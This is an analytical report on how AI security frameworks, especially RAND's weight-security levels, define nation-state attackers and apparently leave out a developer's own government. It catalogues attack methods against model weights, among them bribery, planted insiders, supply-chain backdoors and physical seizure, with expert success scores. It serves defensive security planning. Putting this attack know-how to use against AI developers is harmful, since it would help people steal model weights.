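# How AI security frameworks define state attackers, and whether they leave out friendly governments

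## What a threat model is and which documents set one for AI developers

Companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have to plan for the possible theft of a model. Researchers, the companies and some governments have published documents on how to do this. Each document describes potential attackers, and the descriptions range from amateurs to the intelligence services of powerful states. An intelligence service may belong to a rival country, an ally, or the country where the developer has its headquarters. A defence that works against a rival's service may offer little protection against the developer's own government, so it matters which of these services a document covers.

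### Model weights and why a state might want them

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent how strongly the nodes of a network connect to one another. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs its tasks well. RAND's (2024) study of how to secure weights uses the term for everything a model learns in this way, including a related set of values called biases.

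RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, calls the weights an AI company's crown jewels, largely for economic reasons. The weights are the product of computing power, data and algorithmic know-how. For OpenAI's GPT-4, RAND cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is a year's work by one specialised chip) and a reported cost of $78 million. The reported cost for Google's Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million. Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, and computing power to run it. A thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Newer models have overtaken the ones behind these figures, but theft is still worthwhile because a model costs far more to make than to run.

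A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model. Many of its safeguards are part of the service it runs around the model, such as filtering content, watching for misuse and closing the accounts of people who break its rules. None of these apply when a thief runs the model on their own machines. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

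RAND also concentrated on weights because they are easier to guard than other assets, such as the architecture. The weight files run to terabytes, so a developer has some chance of noticing or blocking a copy, whereas an engineer can simply memorize the architecture. This reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download.

A foreign government that steals a frontier model gets it without years of investment, and can use it for cyber operations or weapons research without anyone monitoring its use. But in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee points out that a country would harm its diplomatic relations if the world learned it had stolen a frontier model from the United States. He also suggests that a thief might get only one chance, because AI companies would tighten their security afterwards, though he would not be surprised if attackers had many.

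A government on good terms with the developer can often just buy access to a model, but a contract may not let it use the model in ways the developer can neither see nor refuse. A private copy would allow that, and would also let the government's specialists look for the model's weaknesses undisturbed or work out what a rival could do with the same files. These motives are plausible inferences, and they don't show that any friendly government has acted on them.

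### What a threat model does

A threat model states which attackers, aims and methods a defence is meant to withstand. The glossary entry *threat modeling*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the process as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, publishes a guide for ordinary users. Its *Your Security Plan* reduces threat modelling to what you need to protect and from whom, on the premise that protecting everything all the time is impractical and exhausting. The guide's *Threat model* entry adds what those people might want from the data and how they might get it.

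No developer can defend against everyone, so its list of expected attackers shapes its security budget. If a developer expects only criminals who break in over the internet, its security team will buy hardware login keys, fast software patching and network monitoring, and will probably not restrict its own engineers' access. If it also expects a foreign intelligence service to pay one of those engineers, it will add background checks, a rule that two people must approve any export of the weights, and copy-resistant interfaces, which let staff work with the weights without reading them out in full. (RAND notes that most uses of the weights do not need flexible access to the whole set, so these interfaces disrupt less work than one might expect.) Most of these measures do not help against a government that arrives with a court order. For that, the developer needs lawyers and a procedure for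 checking what the order covers.

If a threat model leaves out an attacker, the developer does not budget for defenses against it. Some defenses built for other attackers may also work against it, but nobody will have tested whether they do.

The choice of which attacker aims to cover also matters. RAND's study deals only with theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. It describes protecting a model from tampering and preventing misuse of the ordinary paid service as important, but covers neither. A company that relied on the study alone would have no plan against sabotage.

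*Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) explains that in threat modelling, the word "attacker" merely distinguishes who is attacking a system from who is defending it, with no moral judgement attached. Calling one's own government an attacker therefore need not be an accusation. A government may want a model's weights for reasons that most of its citizens would applaud, but the developer still has to decide in advance how it will respond to a request for them or a break-in.

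People who plan their own security routinely count their government as a possible attacker. EFF's *About Surveillance Self-Defense* names "the government", along with parents, prying employers, stalkers and abusive partners, as someone from whom a reader may have something to protect. Levy and Schneier also count government agencies that conduct surveillance among the security field's standard attackers. By contrast, RAND observed in 2024 that discussions about the security of commercial companies often left out high-priority operations by any nation-state.

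### Home, allied and friendly states

The home state is the country where a developer is legally based. An allied state has close security or intelligence ties to the home state, and "friendly state" covers both. All of these terms are relative to the developer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, is a home service for OpenAI in San Francisco but an allied service for Mistral in Paris, whose home services are French. The phrase "foreign intelligence services" therefore includes the French services but not the NSA in a Californian security plan, and the reverse in a Parisian one.

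"Friendly" describes ties between governments, not how an intelligence service will treat a particular company. It is also narrower than "not an enemy". Some governments keep a legal list of foreign adversaries, and many countries are neither on such a list nor close allies of the government that keeps it.

A friendly state can get a developer's weights in several ways. In a lawful demand, it uses a legal power, such as a warrant or an order. The company receives a document, knows who is asking, and can consult a lawyer. In covert access, the state gets the weights without the developer's knowledge or consent, for example when an intelligence service breaks into the developer's network.

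Pressure on individual staff is harder to classify. An officer approaches an engineer with money, a threat or an appeal to patriotism, and the engineer copies the files without the employer's knowledge. EFF's (2025) handout on security planning describes an "insider threat" as a person in your trusted network who could betray your security. A state-compromised insider is an employee or contractor who does this for a government, willingly or under pressure. An engineer who does it for their own government may not consider it betrayal.

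Government access can be both lawful and covert, although people often use the words as opposites. A government can use a legal power to gain access without the developer knowing. For example, a court might lawfully order a cloud company to hand over a customer's files and forbid it to tell the customer, which makes the access covert from the customer's position.

### Who writes the documents, and with what force

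The documents that describe attackers for AI developers fall into three families: research tiers, developers' own frameworks, and government guidance and law.

Research tiers come from outside the companies. The main example is RAND's study, which defines five grades of attacking operation and five matching levels of defence. A draft standard for the highest defence level builds on it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government national-security personnel specialising in information security. They wrote the study for the companies' security teams and the policymakers who deal with them. Following it is voluntary. It is useful because it gives both groups a common vocabulary, so officials can understand a company's answer when they ask how secure it is.

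Developers write the next group of documents themselves. These include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Bengio and colleagues call them Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed a voluntary commitment to publish one, and 12 companies published or updated theirs in 2025. Most rest on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the company will apply stricter security and tighter controls on use. The company needs a threat model to decide which attackers the stricter security must stop. The frameworks are voluntary and have been fairly weak constraints. Bengio and colleagues report that no standardised external audits exist, and they cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

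California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) now requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the bill digest carried by CalMatters. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois have followed with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as leaving companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

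The remaining family is government guidance and law. The European Union's AI Act is binding. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025 to help companies comply with the Act, is voluntary. It covers information security for the most advanced models, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is non-binding guidance. Unlike documents in the other families, these are written by governments, and some of the developers who read them are based in those governments' jurisdictions.

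Wording from one family of documents can also end up in another. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an SB 53 framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A researcher's description of the attacker, including any gaps in it, may therefore appear in a standard and then in a company's framework, which the company must by law put into practice.

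### Three ways to leave an attacker out

A threat model can leave out an attacker by stated exclusion. The *Chrome Security FAQ*, published by Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, places someone who has managed to log in to your device as you outside Chrome's threat model. Such a person can alter programs, change settings and read any file you can read, and no application could offer a serious guarantee against that. The FAQ then tells users what might help instead, such as disk encryption, a screen lock and separate accounts for people who share a computer.

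A stated exclusion is also easy to challenge. In August 2019, the Chrome team announced in the same FAQ that it had added fingerprinting, the tracking of users through distinctive features of their devices, to its threat model. The team generally treats a local user getting around an employer's settings as out of scope, but may count it as a security problem on ChromeOS, where the browser is more closely tied to the operating system.

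A definition can exclude an attacker without naming them, by describing the attack in terms that attacker cannot meet. According to the insurer AXA's guide *Making Claims Clear*, most commercial policies pay for theft only with evidence of "forced and violent" entry or exit. Turning a key counts as force, but violence requires something more, like smashing a window or breaking a lock. If a former employee lets himself in with a copied key, empties the stockroom and locks up behind him, he is a thief, but the policy does not cover what he took. No clause mentions former employees or copied keys, so the shopkeeper finds the exclusion only by checking the definition against that particular kind of burglary, ideally in advance.

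Readers learn even less when a threat model doesn't mention an attacker at all. *Safe at Home* (Slupska, 2019) reviewed forty papers analysing the security of smart homes, with their connected locks, cameras and speakers, and found almost no mention of abusive partners. According to Levy and Schneier, those papers covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 types of threat. Such attackers are not rare. Levy and Schneier cite a survey of US domestic violence shelters in which 85 per cent had worked with survivors whose abusers had stalked them using GPS devices.

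The omission has practical effects, because an abusive partner differs from a burglar in ways that defeat the usual defences. The partner may know the password, share the account, have set up the camera, and be able to demand the phone. Some of the monitoring may pass for care, and Levy and Schneier call the line between watching and watching over blurry. A paper's promise of protection against "unauthorised users" might cover such a person on a generous reading, but the protection would not have been designed with that person in mind. If the paper does not mention abusive partners, a reader cannot tell whether they were considered and excluded or never considered.

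## RAND's tiers grade attackers by capability, with one stated assumption

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) grades attacks on AI companies by the skill, time and money behind them. The definitions name no country, so the top grades cover any government with enough resources, including the developer's own. But when the researchers judged how well each kind of attack would work, they mostly assumed the attacker was a foreign state working in secret. The security levels are based on those judgements, so a company that reaches the highest level may have less protection against its own government than the level's definition suggests.

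### How the researchers built the scale

The researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior company staff, eight of whom worked on information security. The others were six government officials, six prominent security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND gives no nationalities in this breakdown, so a reader can't tell which governments the officials served.

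The researchers first defined five grades of attacking operation, OC1 to OC5, with advice from the experts. They then listed the methods, which they call attack vectors, that a thief could use to get at a model's weights. Next, the experts estimated how likely each grade of operation was to succeed with each method. Finally, the researchers matched defences to the methods and grouped the defences into five security levels.

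RAND included an attack method on its list for one of three reasons. Most methods had a documented case of real-world use. RAND included some others because most of the experts who commented on them thought they were new but likely. For a few advanced methods that only states use, several experts testified that real cases existed but had never become public. RAND needed this testimony because the public record of state operations is thin, and many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

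### Five grades of operation

The definitions give rough upper limits. An operation belongs to a grade if it is less capable than, or comparable to, the team described.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Resources and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no prior access to the company |
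| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no prior access; also insiders, who have fewer resources but much more access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same kinds of state resources |

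OC4 and OC5 cover hackers, spies who recruit human sources, and people who carry out physical operations. Each grade also includes everything attackers in the grades below it can do.

RAND gives each grade a title, such as "Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" for OC4 and "Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" for OC5. It says the title is an intuitive example and the definition under it takes precedence. Neither the titles nor the definitions mention a country. An NSA operation with 1,000 experts and a billion dollars is OC5 whether its target is in Beijing or San Francisco.

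Nevo and colleagues come closest to specifying a nationality in their examples of OC4 attackers, which include leading state-sponsored groups and "many foreign intelligence agencies across the world". "Foreign" could mean that the agencies belong to other countries, although the researchers don't say which country they are foreign to. It could also mean that the agencies collect foreign intelligence, as the CIA does. Neither meaning excludes anyone, because the sentence begins "This includes" and so only gives examples. When RAND describes the same attackers again in the text on the fourth security level, it writes "many intelligence agencies" without "foreign", which suggests that the word wasn't important to the definition. The examples for OC5 refer simply to the world's most capable nation-states.

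The researchers also used American operations to show how large state hacking can be. They cite press reports that US spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants (hidden devices or programs) in other people's equipment. They also note that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Their other figures concern China and North Korea. Since the United States serves as a yardstick for the top grade, it would be odd to treat that grade as excluding it.

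The grades describe operations, so the same intelligence service can appear at more than one grade. RAND estimates that the leading nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. A friendly state capable of an OC5 operation might therefore never run one against a developer it could ask for the weights. If it did want to get them covertly, it might budget for an OC4 operation.

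Attackers whose strength doesn't come from spending are hard to place on a single scale. RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access, and that it has combined these into one ranking. Serving a court order on a developer may take one official a few days and very little money, which looks like OC1, but legal cover first appears as a resource at OC4. Insiders posed a similar problem, since a disgruntled researcher has little money but a great deal of access. RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate. The definitions contain no similar adjustment for a government with legal power over the company.

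### Thirty-eight methods, scored from 1 to 5

The 38 attack methods fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing login credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

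Nevo and colleagues score each method from 1 to 5 for each grade of operation. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. They count a method as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if the theft needs further steps. They assume that the target is an average technology company with only basic security, plus any particular defence the method is meant to defeat.

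The score also depends on whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk. The same act can carry very different risks for foreign and home states. For example, a foreign agent may go to prison for entering a data centre that a home agent may have a warrant to enter.

A few of the scores show the range:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
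| Exploiting known flaws in software that the company hasn't updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Organisationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Break-in by armed agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

OC5 operations get the top score on 20 of the 38 methods, including all five kinds of human intelligence. Their lowest score is 2, for planting backdoors in security products and for military takeover. On nine methods, all three lower grades score 1 and at least one state grade scores higher, although RAND gives the number as eight in its text. Four of the nine involve physical access and two involve human intelligence, so much of what sets states apart on this scale is not done at a computer.

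A score reflects the chance that a single operation succeeds, so a state that tries several times has a higher overall chance. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success (a score of 2) and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

The scores are less exact than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or written remarks, so RAND describes the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and unusual access to networks. They also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower grades. The scores are therefore least certain for state attackers who work through people or physical access to premises, where a government has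 its greatest advantages over a company on its own territory.

### From scores to security levels

Each security level corresponds to a grade of attacker. RAND defines the first four levels by what a system can likely thwart: amateur attempts at SL1, most opportunistic efforts by professionals at SL2, crime syndicates or insiders at SL3, and most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions at SL4. RAND uses weaker wording for SL5, a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

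RAND also gives a benchmark for each level, a list of the minimum defences it thinks a system needs. It used the scores to help decide which defences to put in each level. A defence against a method belongs in the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 for that method. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Placing an agent as a job candidate first scores above 1 at OC4, which points to SL4. Military takeover first scores above 1 at OC5, which points to SL5.

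The researchers then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly so that a single failure wouldn't expose the weights. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. At SL5 the company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users, and even staff with approved access can't carry large amounts of data out of the room. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

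Some of the experts thought the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. The SL5 benchmark is therefore better understood as a considered compromise than as a tested result.

### The foreign-nation assumption

At the end of chapter 5, RAND gives six reasons why its assessments may understate the threat. For example, states may have methods that the experts have never heard of, and most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. The sixth reason is that most of RAND's analysis of state actors "assumes an attempt by a foreign nation to surreptitiously exfiltrate model weights", meaning to copy them out in secret. RAND warns that developers will find it significantly harder to secure their weights than the study implies if they are based in a country whose intelligence services have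 a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil.

The assumption is that the attacker is foreign and works in secret. A domestic intelligence service that secretly breaks into the developer's network meets only the second condition, and a domestic official who arrives openly with a court order meets neither.

RAND's analysis covers allied intelligence services; its gap concerns the home state. If British intelligence secretly copied weights from a company in California, the analysis would apply just as it would to a Chinese operation, because both are covert theft by a foreign nation. An ally that had help from the home state's own intelligence service would be harder to classify, since it might be able to use some of the home state's powers.

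In its warning about home soil, RAND names no country and doesn't define what counts as a history of such operations. A developer in a democracy could assume the warning is about authoritarian states, while another in the same country might think of domestic surveillance programmes and decide that it applies to them. A government using such powers against a company for the first time would have no relevant history. The warning also includes no estimate of how much harder the task becomes, no adjusted scores and no extra defences.

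The warning is also easy to miss, because it isn't in the study's summary, its conclusion or the chapter that defines the security levels. Someone who wants to know what SL5 means will probably turn to that chapter, where they won't learn that the scores behind the benchmark mostly rest on the assumption that the thief is foreign.

### What this does to the claim that SL5 withstands OC5

By definition, an SL5 system should plausibly stop most OC5 operations, a category that includes top-priority operations by the developer's own government. But the SL5 benchmark draws on scores that mostly assume a foreign state acting in secret. A developer that implemented the whole benchmark could plausibly claim that it would stop most secret operations by foreign states, even top-priority ones, but RAND's analysis wouldn't support the same claim about the developer's own government.

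Military takeover is the clearest example. The experts scored it 1 at OC4 and 2 at OC5, which makes sense if the soldiers have to come from abroad, since few states would invade a country to steal an AI model. But the home state's soldiers are already there. If the experts had scored the home state separately and given its OC4 operations more than a 20 per cent chance of success, RAND's rule would have placed the defences against a takeover in SL4 instead of SL5. Many other methods already score above 1 at OC4, so a higher score for the home state wouldn't move the defences against them to a different level, but the listed defences might turn out to be too weak.

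For many of the 38 methods, the attacker's nationality makes little difference. A flaw in a login server works equally well for a hacker in Maryland and a hacker in Moscow, and an isolated network keeps both out. If all the methods were like this, the foreign-nation assumption would be harmless, because a defence that could stop 1,000 foreign experts would also stop 1,000 domestic ones.

An attacker needs only one route that works. Nevo and colleagues warn that in most cases weakness to a single method can compromise a company's security, and RAND adds that extra spending on one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. A developer may have excellent protection against malicious code and still lose its weights through its building, its staff or its suppliers. So one method that works much better at home than from abroad could be enough to undo the claim, even if the home state has no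 advantage in the others.

RAND describes its benchmarks as information for security teams, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. It also asks readers to adapt their defences if they expect different attackers from the ones it assessed. A developer could do this by rescoring the 38 methods with its own government as the attacker. The risk is that people will use "SL5" as shorthand in a contract or company policy and leave out the warning from chapter 5.

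### RAND's 2026 reports

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems more capable or more efficient. These are harder to guard than weights because people also carry them in their heads and can give one away in a short conversation. The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The report lists 44 attack methods in the same nine categories and sets out five "insight security levels" to match OC1 to OC5.

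They reprint the 2024 definitions of the five grades, including the examples that mention foreign intelligence agencies, but they don't repeat the warning about home soil. It is missing from all six chapters, including the one on attack methods, where one would expect it. The words "domestic" and "allied" don't appear in those chapters or in the detailed lists of attacks and defences, and "host" there refers only to computer systems.

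"Foreign" also appears in a few places outside the OC4 examples. One is a warning that foreign adversaries have used long romantic relationships to get information. Another is a rule for the highest level, which limits access to certain insights to people cleared under a single country's system, such as cleared US persons, and forbids routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. The rule therefore treats allied governments as outsiders, while the home government may vet the staff.

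The assumption may remain even though the warning is absent. The researchers say they followed the 2024 method for scoring, and they took 38 of their 44 attack methods from the earlier study. Their experts may well have pictured a foreign state again, but a reader of the 2026 report has less reason to suspect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their framework as a way to work out what it would take to protect an insight against "a specified class of adversary", which leaves the developer to specify the adversary. A developer that had its own government in mind could use the framework, but nothing in those chapters would warn it that the scores might be too low.

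The 2026 list also drops a method that bears on friendly governments. The 2024 list included "organizationally approved access", which, going by its name, is access the company agrees to give. It scored 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. The 2026 list covers ways to acquire insights "without authorization". A company that hands over its insights at an official's request has arguably authorised the transfer, so the list may exclude this case by definition. The chapter doesn't explain the removal, which may have had a different reason.

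RAND's real-world examples of attacks include some by friendly services, such as Australian intelligence officers bugging East Timor's cabinet room in 2004 and a reported NSA operation that put malware into network equipment on its way to Syria. Those operations had foreign targets, but in another example, from 1980, US drug enforcement agents used a telescope to read labels inside an apartment across the street. RAND's researchers evidently know that Western governments use these methods, sometimes in law enforcement, but they draw no separate conclusion about a developer's own government.

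RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities that run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was out of reach, but it now considers such a facility possible with proven technology, provided that users accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. The aims are also wider than in 2024, since the design is meant to guard against manipulation and misuse of a model as well as theft.

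The summary of the proposal describes the attackers as "the most-advanced nation-state adversaries". It names no country and doesn't distinguish foreign states from the home state. *Applying STPA* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides about securing an AI data centre, uses a similar phrase, "nation-state threat actor", and also names no country. A summary and a few slides have little room for caveats, so these omissions are weak evidence about what the designers assumed. But RAND recommends the facilities for national security work, and a government that kept its own models in one would presumably read "adversaries" as other governments. A private developer could read the term more broadly, but the summary doesn't say that the design accounts for a state with legal authority over the site.

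## How a government's powers at home change the methods of attack

A government with legal authority over an AI company can reach its models in ways that a foreign intelligence service would find slow, expensive or dangerous. Some of the evidence is in Appendix A of RAND's 2024 study, which illustrates most of the attack methods with real cases. Many of these cases involve American agencies, and a few show a state using its powers on its own territory. RAND mostly leaves that situation out of its scores because it assumes the attacker is a foreign state working in secret.

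### American and allied operations

In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products. Over many decades this gave them classified information from dozens of countries. The weakened encryption exposed a customer's secrets even if the customer used the machines exactly as instructed. RAND lists the operation under "undermining the access control system", as an example of an intentional backdoor (a flaw built in on purpose), and again under supply chain attacks.

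Another alleged backdoor is in Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random-looking numbers that encryption depends on. Anyone who can predict those numbers may be able to work out the keys. RAND cites reports alleging that the NSA planted the backdoor, and mentions similar suspicions about the NSA's influence on other encryption standards. RAND considers backdoors in widely used technology extremely difficult to plant without influence over standards or infrastructure, and describes the NSA's record as mixed.

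EternalBlue and the Vault 7 leak both come under "running unauthorised code". EternalBlue exploits a flaw in Windows file sharing that the NSA reportedly found years before the public learned of it and Microsoft fixed it. The Vault 7 documents, leaked in 2017, described CIA tools for breaking into the main phone and computer operating systems, common web browsers and several makes of router. American companies used the same products, so the same attacks would have worked against them too.

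A government's legal power over people at home can strengthen its attacks abroad, for example by giving it access to zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the zero-days it knows of or keep them to exploit. A Chinese law requires disclosure of zero-days to the state before the software's maker hears of them. RAND gives both as examples of access to zero-days at scale, and thinks that a state with many security specialists could arrange such access fairly easily through legislation.

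RAND's 2026 study (Brass-Gershovich et al.) drops three methods from its list that can draw on a state's influence or legal power: organisationally approved access, intentional backdoors and access to zero-days at scale. This may be a coincidence, because the study also drops methods with no such connection, such as password guessing. It keeps Crypto AG as a supply chain example.

### States acting on their own soil

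RAND's only example of "organizationally approved access" is Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the FBI used with court authorisation to monitor internet use in the late 1990s and early 2000s. RAND lists this method under human intelligence and describes it as an attack with the known cooperation of some or all of an organisation's leaders, perhaps in return for payment. Carnivore is an awkward fit, since a company that obeys a court order hasn't sold its cooperation. The footnote doesn't help, because it cites an FBI page about the spy Robert Hanssen. Still, RAND evidently considered a lawful domestic wiretap relevant to a list of attack methods.

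RAND lists another American case under unauthorised physical access. Border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as he returned to the United States from Chile, and pressured him into letting them search his phone. NASA had issued the phone, so one federal agency was searching another's equipment. RAND says states often get into people's devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection.

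A government can also use its powers over its own territory against visitors. RAND cites news reports that someone was believed to have copied the contents of Carlos Gutierrez's laptop during his trip to China in late 2007, when he was US commerce secretary. An engineer who takes a laptop to a conference abroad faces a similar risk.

The most forceful case occurred in Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup, when the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. RAND lists this under military takeover, which it says entails enormous cost and will probably provoke significant retaliation. Those consequences would follow an invasion, but Myanmar's army was seizing control of the government that might have stopped it. Because this was a coup, it is weak evidence of how an elected government would treat an AI company.

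### Counting the examples by attacker

Thirty examples in Appendix A point to a particular state as the actual, alleged or possible attacker:

| Category | US or allied | Designated adversary | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Physical access | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 0 | 3 | 0 |
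| Human intelligence | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 16 | 1 |

The count covers every bulleted example whose wording points to a country or one of its agencies. It includes tools, policies and suspected backdoors as well as completed operations. It excludes unnamed "state actors" and companies acting for themselves. Each operation counts once, in the first category where RAND identifies the attacker, so Crypto AG appears under access control, not supply chain. The adversaries are China, Cuba and Russia (including the Soviet Union), which the US government has formally listed as foreign adversaries. The "other" case is Myanmar.

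Different counting rules would change the totals. The count excludes Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, because the appendix's text doesn't name who was responsible, although a news headline in the footnotes calls it a US-Israeli attack. A few other attacks are linked to China or Iran only in a footnote. Two of the Chinese examples, the Gutierrez laptop and a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential material to China, are judgement calls. The totals include only attacks that have become public, so they don't measure how often each state attacks.

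All 13 cases in the first column involve the United States. Germany appears only as the CIA's partner in Crypto AG, so there is no case of an ally acting alone. (The 2026 study has one, the Australian bugging of East Timor's cabinet room.)

The American examples are mostly about encryption and software flaws. Seven of the 16 adversary examples are about recruiting, planting or threatening people, and the only American entry in that category is Carnivore. RAND gives no reason to think that Western services recruit fewer people, but a security team that learned from these examples might expect a Chinese or Russian officer to approach its engineers and never consider that an American one could.

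### Foreign, allied and home services compared

RAND's experts did not rate the methods separately for foreign, allied and home services, so the comparison below is this report's own analysis. It draws on RAND's descriptions of the methods and on US surveillance law, and it contains no scores. The example is a developer in California, and the ally is usually Britain. "Foreign" means a country that is neither home nor allied.

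The table describes how the home service's position differs from the foreign service's:

| Category | Cost | Legality | Chance of detection | Fear of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal leverage over the company | Much lower | Lawful if a statute covers the demand | The company knows, but may have to keep it secret | No foreign reprisal; the company may go to court |
| Pressure on staff | Lower | Asking for help may be lawful; blackmail isn't | Lower, since staff may see no reason to report it | Much lower |
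| Supplier cooperation | Lower if the supplier is in the country | Lawful with a valid order | Low for both | Lower, though the supplier may lose customers |
| Physical entry | Much lower | Lawful with a warrant | High if officers arrive openly, but this no longer deters them | Much lower |
| Interception | Lower | Lawful with a valid order, but home law may also restrict it | Low for both | Much lower |

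The US government can legally order a company in California to give it access. A foreign service usually has no such authority, so it has to build influence. RAND describes investments or grants that look innocent at first and later become a means of forcing access. This takes money and patience, and a careful company can vet its investors.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is one such power. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, a special court approved the government's procedures for up to a year at a time. The government could then direct communications companies to help it collect foreign intelligence from foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. A company could challenge a directive in that court. If it lost and still refused to comply, the court could hold it in contempt.

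Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing directives stay binding until they expire. Lawmakers and congressional aides say the court gave its latest approval, for one year, in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service points out that companies' protection from lawsuits also continues, though some commentators suggested that companies might resist the old directives for fear of losing it. The Service adds that in 2008 the court decided it could enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired. Lawmakers appeared to be in no rush to restore the power in mid-July, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

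Section 702 would be a weak basis for demanding model weights, because its purpose was to collect intelligence on foreigners, not to obtain a company's own files. But it does establish that a government can compel a private company to help with surveillance under classified court orders.

An ally normally can't give orders to a Californian company. It can ask the American government for help, or use its own law if the company has an office or data centre on its territory. The ally's legal position, and how hard it is to get what it wants, therefore depend on where the company operates. If the company discovered the ally using covert methods, the ally would risk a diplomatic row, but probably not the sanctions a hostile state might face.

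Other attackers can also target a channel built for lawful demands. Experts told RAND that even systems with several layers of defence may give certain people, such as those in the legal department or law enforcement, emergency access to all the relevant encryption keys. RAND was particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many of the other defences.

RAND observes that states can have substantial leverage over individuals, including the power to jail them. A foreign intelligence service can jail only people within its reach, so it may threaten a staff member's relatives instead. RAND's examples include accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families.

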